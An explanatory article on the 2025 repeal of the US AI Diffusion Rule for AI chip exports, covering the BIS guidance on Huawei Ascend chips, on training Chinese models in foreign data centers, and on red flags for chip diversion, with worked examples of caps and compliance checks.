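# Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department and the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule

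## The AI Diffusion Rule and the May 2025 decision to drop it

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US export regulation on the chips that train and run the largest AI models. The Biden administration issued it a week before leaving office. In principle, it required a government license to send such chips to any country. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department under its new secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would repeal the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The announcement left the rule's text in the regulations, and the department said it would publish a separate regulation to complete the repeal.

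The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency behind these steps, controls exports of civilian and dual-use goods. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) sort goods into numbered classes and specify which destinations require a license for each. Officials judge applications under a published policy, which may be a "presumption of approval", meaning they normally grant the license, or a "presumption of denial", meaning they normally refuse it. US jurisdiction over an item continues after export, so a foreign buyer may also need permission to resell a controlled chip to a third country. The EAR also cover many chips made outside the United States with certain US technology or equipment.

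BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip falls under the strictest class, 3A090.a, at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 if its performance density is high enough. In October 2022 BIS began requiring licenses to send such chips to China. A year later it extended the requirement to other countries of concern, and to companies anywhere with headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. BIS had been worried that even a few chips might reach the wrong country, and in January 2025 it also began to address very large numbers of chips going almost anywhere.

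### What the rule required

The AI Diffusion Rule, officially the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), extended the license requirement worldwide but exempted most buyers under various conditions. Exemption was easiest for companies in 18 allied countries and territories: the United Kingdom, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Ireland, Spain, Italy, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A company located in any of the 18, with its headquarters and any parent in the same group or the United States, could keep buying without a license. It had to certify that it would not pass the chips to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model. The existing presumption of denial remained for Country Group D:5 and Macau.

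All other countries, about 120 by the count in SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, US scraps Biden administration's curb on AI chip exports* (2025), fell into a middle group that included India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The rule capped the licensed chips installed in each of these countries at a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. BIS would presume approval until licensed exports reached the cap and refuse applications after that. A government that gave Washington security assurances could have its cap doubled.

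Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the period, shows what this meant in hardware. Nvidia rates the chip's SXM version at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, leaving aside a shortcut called sparsity that doubles the advertised figure. Multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the control threshold. Dividing 790 million by 15,832 gives roughly 49,900 chips. That agrees with the 50,000 "advanced GPUs" per country in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the fact sheet for the rule. The same division works for the other limits:

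| Limit for the middle group | TPP | In H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per recipient per year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | about 49,900 |
| Country cap with security assurances | 1,580 million | about 99,800 |
| Approved national operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | about 40,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | about 319,900 |

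Because the caps limited computing power, a chip twice as fast as the H100 would have counted as two H100s, and the allowance would have covered about 25,000 of the faster chips.

A country could import far more chips than its cap, because the cap excluded small orders and chips for data center operators that BIS had vetted. A vetted operator with "national" validated end user status could come from any country outside D:5 and Macau, and had its own allowance in each country where it operated. BIS set those allowances about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Three such operators in one country could together have held some 960,000 H100s there by 2027, about nineteen times the country cap. Each operator first had to obtain the status from BIS, through what BIS described as an intensive application process.

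"Universal" validated end users, headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies, could build data centers almost anywhere under a single authorization. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and could place no more than 7% in any other single country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

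The rule's other new control covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run a copy of it. It applied to closed models, whose weights had not been published, if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. Applications to export these weights outside the allied group faced a presumption of denial, though companies from the group could, under security conditions, keep them in data centers anywhere except D:5 countries and Macau. BIS did not control published weights or the weights of closed models weaker than the best published one. It also put no new limits on using a model over the internet, so a customer in Warsaw or Riyadh could still have queried the most advanced American systems.

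### Effective in January, with compliance in May

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the rule effective on January 13, 2025, but delayed the compliance date to May 15 for most provisions and to January 2026 for some of the security requirements on stored weights. The bureau's question-and-answer page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, explained that some parts, such as the license exceptions, applied immediately so that companies able to move quickly could use them.

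By May the rule had been part of the EAR for four months, and an announcement could not remove it. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) and AP's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* both reported the rescission as done, so many readers would have thought the rule was already gone. The public comment period was also still open. It ran to May 15, and just after it closed, the docket of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) listed 67 comments.

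### The announcement

The news came out in two stages, starting on May 7, when a spokesperson called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a "much simpler" one. President Trump was about to visit Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025) reported that both countries were lobbying hard for looser limits before the deadline. Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Rescind Global Chip Curbs, Prep New AI Restrictions* also mentioned the trip as background to the decision. The timing fits a concession to the Gulf states, but the approaching compliance date would explain it just as well.

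The formal press release followed on May 13, with a PDF dated May 12. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), a client note from the law firm Akin Gump, recorded that the department had "initiated" a rescission. The version on the Bureau of Industry and Security's website, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), has "announced a rescission". BIS revised the release within days, including its wording on Huawei's chips. In both versions, BIS had not yet formalized the rescission but planned to publish a regulation doing so and to issue a replacement "in the future". Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* pointed out that BIS gave neither a timeline nor the replacement's intended content.

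BIS gave two reasons. The first was that the requirements would have stifled innovation and burdened companies with paperwork. A license application did need an actual purchase order and a separate TPP calculation for each country, licenses generally lasted a year, and a universal operator had to notify BIS 180 days before shipping chips to a new data center. But the White House had expected the overwhelming majority of orders to qualify for the small-order exception, so most of the burden would have fallen on companies building large data centers.

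BIS's second reason was diplomatic. It argued that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. This complaint is harder to answer, because the allied list divided existing alliances. It included only ten of the European Union's 27 members. The European Commission objected on the day the Biden administration announced the rule, when Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said in a joint statement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. A defender of the rule could reply that the second tier was a starting position, since governments could double their caps by making security commitments. Even so, Poland, a NATO ally, would have had to negotiate for what Germany received automatically.

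The release's practical effect came from one sentence, which said that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, had instructed enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. The release set no end date and did not address the rule's provisions individually. That caused some confusion, because the Diffusion Rule had also moved an older license requirement for Country Group D:5 into a new section. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, the bureau later had to confirm that it was still enforcing the older requirement. The bureau did not intend to relax controls on China, and on the day of the release it issued three guidance documents meant to tighten them.

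### Lutnick's part

The release doesn't mention Lutnick. It quotes Kessler, who promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" with trusted countries and rejected the previous administration's "ill-conceived and counterproductive AI policies". President Trump was also involved. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said at a hearing on May 8 that Trump had confirmed the plan to him, TechTarget reported. Lutnick headed the department and later answered for the decision, but neither the release nor his testimony establishes who made it.

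Lutnick gave his fullest account on June 4, before a Senate appropriations subcommittee. According to Rev's transcript, *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*, he called the rule "very confusing", "illogical" and "hastily rushed through" at the end of the Biden administration. (The White House had claimed ten months of engagement with industry, Congress and allies.) As an example, he said Poland's prime minister had sought him out to ask what he had done to deserve "tier three". Poland was in the middle tier; the bottom one was for countries under an arms embargo. Poland's grievance was still real, but the mistake is odd because Lutnick's own department had just complained about "second-tier status".

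Lutnick also outlined a replacement, under which allies could buy AI chips if an approved American company ran the data center and another approved American company ran the cloud service on it. "So we control it while it's over there," he said. This resembles the old rule's universal operators without the country caps. It was stricter for some allies. Under the Diffusion Rule, a French company could have bought H100s for its own data center in France without a license, but Lutnick's formula, taken literally, would have required it to bring in an American operator.

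Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat who was questioning Lutnick, was worried about where the computing power would end up. Coons said the old rule required more than half of AI computing to be in America, but the 50% floor applied only to the chips of approved American operators. Lutnick agreed with the goal and said the administration's new deal with the UAE met it by requiring the Emiratis to finance data centers in the United States with as many chips as they bought for themselves.

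### Would the caps have handed markets to China?

The companies that sell chips and cloud services were the clearest winners. Nvidia had called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". On May 7 it welcomed a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to build infrastructure on American chips and reduce the trade deficit, SiliconANGLE reported. Its shares rose 3.1% on the news, according to The Spokesman-Review. Microsoft and Oracle had objected that the limits would lose them business abroad without harming China as intended. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, had complained in January that the government was rushing out a major policy without proper consultation and would cede markets to competitors.

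Cruz made the industry's case most bluntly when he said the Biden plan "would've handed over key markets to China". The argument is that a country that reaches its cap will buy Chinese chips instead, and its engineers will then build on Chinese hardware for years.

Lutnick's own testimony undercuts the industry's argument in the near term. He told Coons that China was probably making about 200,000 advanced chips a year. Even if each chip had matched an H100, a year's output would have filled the caps of only four middle-group countries, leaving none for buyers in China. Coons said he did not accept that China would supply the UAE if the United States declined to. The industry's argument is stronger over a longer period, since Chinese output could grow and a customer turned away in 2026 might not come back. How much stronger depends on how good the Chinese chips were and whether BIS would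 have raised the caps in its annual reviews.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported the rule in a statement on April 30, 2025, but wanted a lower limit on what middle-group buyers could get without a license and more money for enforcement. It also proposed letting countries with secure data centers obtain more chips through government agreements. As evidence of smuggling, it cited couriers who had hidden chips in a false baby bump and packed them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American firms should concentrate on innovation instead of telling "tall tales". Both companies had money at stake, since Nvidia sells to the countries that faced caps and Anthropic competes for chips with data centers in those countries.

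### Data centers abroad and diverted chips

On July 31, 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. They conceded that critics had "rightfully" found the rule complicated and burdensome, but they wanted to preserve the provisions that kept most AI infrastructure in the United States and set security standards for the rest. Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) quotes their argument that companies were "eager" to move much of this infrastructure abroad because foreign governments were offering generous subsidies.

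The administration responded with the matching investment Lutnick had described to Coons. This is a weaker safeguard than the old one because a matching clause binds only the country that signs it. The old 75% floor applied to every universal operator and the 50% floor to every American one, wherever they built.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) wrote to Lutnick on June 27 about a reported allowance of 500,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE under the Gulf deals. Each year's allowance would be ten times what the Diffusion Rule's basic cap allowed a country over three years, though approved operators could have brought in many more. The committee asked for limits on computing power, as in the Diffusion Rule, instead of chip counts, because 500,000 chips of a later generation would be far more powerful than 500,000 current ones. It also wanted to bar Chinese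 companies and nationals from the data centers housing the chips, including by remote access.

Senate Democrats were more worried about the partners. In a letter to Lutnick and Rubio, they noted that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had worked with Huawei and held joint exercises with China's military. They feared that the Chinese military could use Gulf data centers to train models to use against American troops. Lutnick's requirement that an American operator run the data centers would address part of this concern, because the operator would see who rents the machines. Its protection would depend on how well the operator checked its customers, and in the summer of 2025 Lutnick had stated the requirement in testimony but no regulation imposed it.

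Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* warned that separate government-to-government deals could fragment the export control regime and make it easier to divert chips to China. This is plausible, since a smuggler can look for the country with the loosest terms. But the Diffusion Rule could also have been evaded. Its small-order exception allowed each recipient about 1,700 H100s a year without a license, and a smuggler with several shell companies could have claimed that allowance several times. Anthropic had wanted the limit lowered.

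Supporters of the repeal also wanted certainty. In a July 17 letter to Lutnick, Representative Mark Alford (2025), a Missouri Republican, praised Trump's Gulf deals, asked for "a stable exporting structure" and pointed to the elements Lutnick had outlined in June. Six days later, Lutnick said the administration was still working on the replacement, according to Export Compliance Daily.

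## The warning about Huawei's Ascend chips

The chip industry had argued that countries that could not get American chips would buy Chinese ones. On the day BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, it warned companies worldwide that using the best Chinese chips could break American law. The warning was mainly about Huawei's Ascend AI processors, China's main rival to Nvidia's. Lichtenbaum (2025) writes in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that BIS wanted to deter US and foreign companies from using Chinese chips in place of American ones. Lichtenbaum, a lawyer at Covington & Burling, is a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration.

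### How American law reaches a Chinese chip

Ordinarily, BIS has no say over a chip that a Chinese company designs, makes and sells. Its claim to Ascend depends on the foreign direct product rule, the part of the EAR that covers foreign-made goods. The argument in BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) has four steps:

1. A Chinese company that designed a chip powerful enough for class 3A090 probably used American software or technology, or had the chip made on equipment derived from American technology. Either would bring the chip under the EAR, even if the factory was outside China.
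2. The designer sent its design files to the factory, and the factory sent back finished chips. Both transfers probably needed a BIS license, even between two companies in China.
3. If nobody obtained those licenses, making the chip probably violated the EAR.
4. General Prohibition 10 (GP10), a provision of the EAR, forbids anyone who knows of a violation to deal with the item involved. That rules out buying, selling, financing, transporting, storing, servicing or using the chip.

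BIS added that production probably needed a license for another reason if certain companies on the Entity List took part. The list, which includes Huawei, names foreign parties that need a license for goods others can buy freely, and BIS usually denies these licenses.

BIS published no evidence about how Huawei had made any particular chip. Its inference would fail for a chip designed without American software and made on equipment that was not based on American technology. Stan (2026) points out in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* that Huawei has spent years working around US restrictions on production tools. The argument could therefore weaken for later generations of chips.

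The guidance names three chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, but BIS called the list illustrative. The same presumption covers any 3A090-level chip from a company located or headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or with an ultimate parent there. Penalties can include prison, fines and loss of export privileges. BIS promised not to pursue anyone who obtains a chip solely for technical analysis, such as destructive testing to find out what it can do.

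### When a buyer "knows"

A data center operator in Nairobi cannot see how Huawei makes its chips, which would normally be a good defense to a GP10 charge. But the EAR's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is so, and BIS asserted in the guidance that there was a "high probability" that making these chips had required a license. This weakens the defense for anyone who has read the guidance. A company that has never seen it could still plead ignorance, though a large buyer with export lawyers would struggle to be believed.

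BIS had used GP10 this way once before. Until 2022, the provision mostly came up when a company discovered that it had exported something illegally and had to leave the goods alone until BIS granted a waiver. Lichtenbaum explains that after Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS published a list of aircraft that had flown into Russia or Belarus in apparent violation of the EAR. Anyone who then serviced a listed plane would have difficulty denying that they knew about the apparent violation. Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) compares the Ascend guidance to an "is informed" letter, which BIS normally sends to tell a single company that it needs a license. Nvidia had received one earlier that year about the H20, a chip it was selling to China.

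The aircraft precedent is only a partial match because BIS could identify particular planes and the flights they had made. With Ascend, it infers the violation from the chip's type and its designer's nationality.

### Malaysia's Huawei plans

Malaysia nearly became a test of the warning within a week. On May 19, 2025, Deputy Communications Minister Teo Nie Ching said the country would be the first to activate Ascend servers "at national scale", with 3,000 units by 2026. The government distanced itself from the plan a day later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Malaysia Downplays Huawei Deal as US Checks China’s AI Reach* (2025). Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025) reported that the trade ministry then issued a statement describing the project as a private venture between Huawei and a local firm, Skyvast.

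It isn't clear that Huawei supplied any chips. According to Developing Telecoms, Teo had said the first system ran on eight Ascend processors, but *Full-Stack AI Infrastructure Not A Government Initiative, Says MITI* (Kamil, 2025) reported that Huawei had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. Teo's office gave no reason for withdrawing her remarks. American pressure is an obvious explanation, but the episode is weak evidence that the guidance itself changed anyone's mind.

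A Malaysian plan from September 2026 is a better example. Malaysia was leaning toward Huawei chips for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to keep national data under its own control, according to *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* noted that the chip under consideration was the 910C and that Telekom Malaysia, a state-linked company, was managing the project. Nobody had signed anything when the story appeared.

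Suppose Huawei offers Telekom Malaysia a shipment of 910C servers. BIS has named the chip, so the company can't claim it didn't know the presumption applied. Under the guidance, it should check with its supplier before ordering that BIS authorized both the transfer of production technology from the designer to the factory and the transfer of the finished chip back. Producing both authorizations would resolve the problem, but Huawei is unlikely to have them, because BIS generally does not license chip production at this level for China. Huawei could instead claim that it used no American technology, but Telekom Malaysia would have to take its word for it or somehow inspect the factory.

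If Telekom Malaysia goes ahead anyway, BIS could treat ordering the servers, storing them and every day of using them as GP10 activities. A bank that lent the money and a contractor that repaired the servers would be exposed too. Having no American party to the deal would not help, since Crowell's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) interprets the restrictions as covering non-US persons anywhere. The law firm adds that the usual license exceptions for advanced chips don't apply, so each company would need a separate waiver.

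Executives in Kuala Lumpur are unlikely to go to prison. Losing export privileges is a more practical threat, because it could cut a telecom company off from American equipment unrelated to Huawei.

### From "violates" to "risks"

BIS's first press release was worded much more strongly than the guidance. It said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violates US export controls. As written, that covered every Ascend chip, including any that were too slow for class 3A090 or had the right licenses. The revised release, which Akin Gump noted on May 16, mentions only "the risks of using" advanced Chinese chips, "including specific Huawei Ascend chips".

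The guidance falls between the two versions of the release. In it, BIS wrote that using the chips "risks" a violation, but also told companies to presume that GP10 applies. A buyer who read only the revised release might take it as a general caution, but under the guidance, BIS expects buyers to find proof of authorization before ordering.

BIS probably reworded the release to match its guidance, though the change looked like a retreat. An AP report of May 15, in Broadband Breakfast's *China Blasts New U.S. Rule* (2025), already quoted the "risks violating" language from BIS's website. The release no longer said "anywhere in the world", but the guidance still addresses companies "in the United States and abroad". BIS still claimed the same geographic reach, but was less certain in public about whether a violation had occurred.

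### China's response

The warning came days after American and Chinese negotiators agreed to a tariff truce in Geneva, under which the United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 145% to 30% and China lowered its own to 10%. On May 15 the Chinese Commerce Ministry asked Washington to correct its "erroneous practices". By May 19 it said the US had "seriously undermined" the Geneva consensus, according to The Star's *China accuses US of undermining trade talks with warnings against Huawei chips*. The ministry had noticed the new wording but thought it did not change the measure's "discriminatory nature", according to MLex's *China slams US chip export rules as 'discriminatory,' demands immediate correction* (2025).

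China didn't abandon the truce. Even as it made its first protest, it was lifting retaliatory measures as promised, including a ban on rare earth exports to the United States. According to Freshfields, the two countries signed a trade deal on June 24.

On May 21 the ministry threatened the companies themselves. *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips* (Wang, 2025) quotes a statement in which a spokesperson said that anyone who implemented the US restrictions, or helped to, would risk violating Chinese law, including the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

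This puts some companies in a difficult position. A German manufacturer whose Chinese subsidiary runs its software on Ascend servers, for example, risks a GP10 case in the United States if it continues, and liability in China if it stops and cites the guidance. A company that has never used Ascend has an easier choice, because it can buy Nvidia chips for their speed without mentioning BIS.

How far China would go is uncertain. On May 2, 2026, it issued its first order under its 2021 blocking rules, which let the government forbid compliance with foreign laws it considers improper. That order concerned US sanctions on five Chinese companies over Iranian oil (Xing, *Sanctions 2026*, 2026), not chips. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) describes it as a measured step, because China used the older rules instead of a newer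 order with arguably broader reach abroad. Still, companies can no longer assume that China won't use its blocking rules.

Even the technical analysis that BIS exempted may carry a risk in China. The Chinese Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) put TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, on its Unreliable Entity List. The ministry accused TechInsights and other foreign companies of helping governments suppress Chinese businesses, among other things, but did not tie the decision to the BIS guidance.

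### Can BIS enforce it?

BIS cannot create a new offense by publishing guidance, but GP10 and the foreign direct product rule were already in the EAR. Those rules are a convincing basis for enforcement against a company that buys a 910C and runs it, but a weaker one for what BIS officials later told industry groups. They said a company could face GP10 enforcement for supplying any item that a third party would build into an Ascend server, or for updating software that supports the chip. A software update might count as "servicing" the chip, but a company that sells a cooling fan to a server maker isn't obviously using or servicing the processor. Lichtenbaum considers the legal basis for this position unclear and would like BIS to explain its reasoning in an official document.

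BIS would probably also have to show that a violation had occurred, and a presumption in a guidance document is not proof. Crowell believes companies can overcome the presumption but expects this to be hard in practice. The legal question may never arise for most buyers, because a company with an alternative supplier has little reason to spend years arguing about Huawei's factory equipment.

Enforcement inside China is a bigger weakness. BIS can't inspect a Chinese company's data centers, and a company that already can't buy the best American chips has less to lose. The warning therefore matters most in third countries, where buyers want to keep their American suppliers. BIS can also add companies there to the Entity List for acting against US interests, without showing that they broke any US law.

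As of early December 2026, BIS does not appear to have brought a case against anyone for buying, using or servicing an Ascend chip, but it has penalized companies that supplied Huawei. In July 2025, the American chip maker Alpha and Omega Semiconductor agreed to pay $4.25 million after its Chinese facility passed product samples to Huawei. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that BIS said the company had "reason to know", including awareness of a high probability, in 11 of the 15 violations. In June 2026, BIS (2026) announced a $36.2 million penalty against the German company Bosch, half the value of the sensors and software it had sold to Huawei and its affiliates. Bosch's products were foreign-made but subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule.

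These settlements show that BIS will act on the legal concepts behind the Ascend warning, even against a foreign company. But they were easier cases, because BIS could trace goods from a known seller to Huawei and Bosch had reported itself. To prove a violation behind an Ascend chip, investigators would need to know what passed between Huawei and its factory.

When Huawei tried to sell Egypt 2,008 Ascend chips for government data centers in August 2026, Washington competed for the business. *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026) reports that 1,408 were to be the newer Ascend 950, for training, and the other 600 either the 950 or the 910B. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that the State Department had begun assembling a counter-bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. A rival offer gives a friendly government an alternative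 to Huawei and lets Washington avoid deciding whether to punish it for buying Huawei's chips.

BIS does not appear to have withdrawn the guidance or added the Ascend 950 to its list, though the general presumption would cover that chip if it meets the 3A090 limits. An important part of the legal argument is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The November 2026 rule kept that scope while removing most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also introduced a license requirement on American chips for Malaysia, with an exception for US-headquartered companies. This requirement could make Huawei's offer more attractive there.

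## The guidance on training Chinese AI models and on diverted chips

Along with the Ascend warning, BIS issued two documents about American chips on May 13, 2025. One was a policy statement on data centers that train AI models for Chinese companies. The other advised sellers on how to recognize a buyer who might send chips on to China. In both, BIS explained how it would apply rules already in the EAR, and neither document is a regulation.

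### Training models for Chinese companies

A Chinese company that can't import H100s can rent them in a Malaysian data center without ever taking possession of them. In its policy statement, BIS (2025) listed three activities connected with such arrangements that may need a license:

1. Supplying advanced AI chips to a data center operator while knowing that the operator will use them to train models for companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.
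2. Changing the use or user of chips already delivered, so that they now train such models. A Thai operator might do this by reassigning servers from a local bank to a Chinese laboratory.
3. Support by a US person, including any contract, service or employment that may assist the training. This could cover an American engineer who works for the Thai operator.

The sentence introducing the list makes the license requirement depend on knowledge that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. If a Chinese retailer rented 2,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a shopping assistant, and nobody involved had reason to suspect a military use, the policy statement wouldn't call for a license.

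Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes this as a two-step test. A company first determines whether its chips or services will help train a model for a customer from a D:5 country. If so, that is a red flag, and the company must investigate before deciding whether it knows of a weapons or military-intelligence use. The second step is hard for a cloud operator because the same language model could serve a retailer and an intelligence agency. Not asking doesn't protect the company, since knowledge includes awareness of a high probability and BIS wrote that companies may not "self-blind".

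Miller Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* argues that BIS "quietly" introduced potentially broader controls on cloud providers. But the EAR already required a license for any item that a seller knew was going to Chinese military intelligence. The main change was that BIS had now told data centers to suspect Chinese training customers, which makes ignorance a weaker defense. A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded* adds that earlier rules and guidance had mentioned only American cloud providers, whereas BIS now referred specifically to foreign ones.

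The press release was broader than the policy statement. In the release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned about using American chips for "training and inference" of Chinese models. Inference means running a finished model. The three activities in the policy statement cover only training, which BIS defined as feeding a model large quantities of data while optimization algorithms improve its performance. The statement therefore adds no license requirement for inference for a Chinese company with ordinary customers. The omission of inference matters less for military customers, because the older rules would still apply to a company that knowingly ran a model for Chinese military intelligence.

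Here too, BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List without a violation, for example if the company trains a model that "could support" a weapons or military-intelligence use. A Malaysian operator could therefore follow every rule and still lose access to American servers.

### Eleven red flags and seven checks

Concern about Southeast Asia had been growing for months. In April 2025 Singapore warned companies not to use the city-state to evade other countries' chip controls, according to WorldECR's *US issues guidance on advanced chip diversion amid crackdown on third-country shipments* (2025). Singapore had already charged three men with fraud in a case linked to Nvidia chips.

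BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives sellers eleven red flags, which fall into five groups:

| Concern | Red flags |
|---|---|
| New or suddenly growing buyers | No advanced chips received before October 2022, when controls began; a sharp increase since then |
| Hidden owners or addresses | A home address for a commercial quantity; little online presence or conflicting versions of the website; an unknown installation site or undisclosed parent; a recipient, such as a freight forwarder, with no need for the chips; an address shared with a blacklisted party; a virtual office or similar address |
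| Restricted destinations | A purchaser in a country that already requires a license |
| Implausible data centers | No confirmation of enough power, cooling or space |
| Unknown cloud users | No assurance that users are not headquartered in China |

BIS then recommended seven actions for new customers and cloud providers. Sellers should check when the customer was incorporated, who ultimately owns it, and whether its business fits the order. They should tell the customer which destinations need a license and get a signed certification of who will use the chips and for what. The data center should confirm in writing that the user may operate there and that the facility can run the servers, preferably backed by a site visit or an independent audit. Sellers should also find out whether the site can power more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, because a site that large could train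 models for companies in countries of concern.

Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight H100s, draws up to 10.2 kilowatts according to Nvidia's specifications, or 1,275 watts per chip including the rest of the server. At that rate, 10 megawatts would run about 7,800 H100s, roughly a sixth of the Diffusion Rule's basic cap for a whole country. BIS did not specify whether the 10 megawatts also had to cover cooling for the building, which would lower the number. The 10-megawatt mark also becomes looser with each generation of chips. An eight-chip server with Nvidia's newer B200s draws 14.3 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts would run only about 5,600 B200s, but their combined speed would match about 12,700 H100s.

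### A new buyer in Singapore

Suppose a cloud company founded in Singapore in 2024 orders 1,000 eight-chip H100 servers in the summer of 2025 for a rented hall in Johor, Malaysia. It raises the first red flag because it was founded after October 2022. Any honest startup founded since then would raise it too, so this flag is little more than a reason to ask questions.

The company's answers show that its address is a virtual office, and it won't say who owns its parent, a holding company in the British Virgin Islands. The servers would draw 10.2 megawatts, just over the threshold for extra scrutiny, but the data center can confirm only 4 megawatts. That is enough for about 390 servers, so the seller should ask where the other 610 are going. The company also can't say whether its own customers are Chinese.

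A careful seller would refuse the order. But suppose the company comes back with a 12-megawatt lease, a named Singaporean owner and a signed promise not to resell. Commerce was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule at the time, so shipments to Singapore or Malaysia generally did not need a license, and no official would review the sale in advance. Unless the seller had other grounds for suspicion, it could ship the servers and rely on inspecting them later.

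Megaspeed, a real Singaporean cloud provider, fits much of this pattern. It was founded in 2023 and had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia's inspections found equipment containing only about 86,000. These figures don't show where the other 50,000 went, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed has a complicated ownership structure and that its owners may have ties to China.

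Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after BIS issued the guidance. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on December 3, 2026 that the inspections had given Nvidia the impression Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". The inspections did turn up something useful, but late. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang had known since 2024 that the US government was investigating the company.

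### The burden on sellers

Skipping one of the seven checks isn't a violation in itself, but A&O Shearman explains that BIS could treat it as willful avoidance of the facts, and so as "reason to know" that a violation would occur. Ignoring red flags can also increase a penalty. So although the checks are formally voluntary, a company with a lot to lose has good reason to do them all.

WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) describes most of the items in BIS's guidance as consistent with the agency's long-standing "Know Your Customer" advice, and identifies the 10-megawatt threshold as one of the new elements. But applying general advice to every cloud customer takes work. BIS's suggested paperwork includes the headquarters of both customer and end user, the installation address, and a promise to pass the EAR's requirements on to later buyers. Hughes Hubbard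 (2025) told foreign data centers to expect more questions from their suppliers.

BIS published no estimate of what this would cost. A seller didn't have to wait for an official decision, as it would have when applying for a license under the Diffusion Rule, but it had to make the judgment itself and answer for it afterwards. Nvidia can spread the expense of inspectors over billions of dollars in sales, but a small server reseller can't.

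The attestation BIS suggested for cloud providers is also broader than the license requirement. Providers would attest that they are not giving D:5 companies access to advanced chips for training models, whether or not the models have a military use. The Chinese retailer training its shopping assistant would not trigger the license requirement under the policy statement, but its cloud provider couldn't honestly sign the attestation. A cautious chip seller might therefore turn down business that BIS had not prohibited.

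### How many chips reached China

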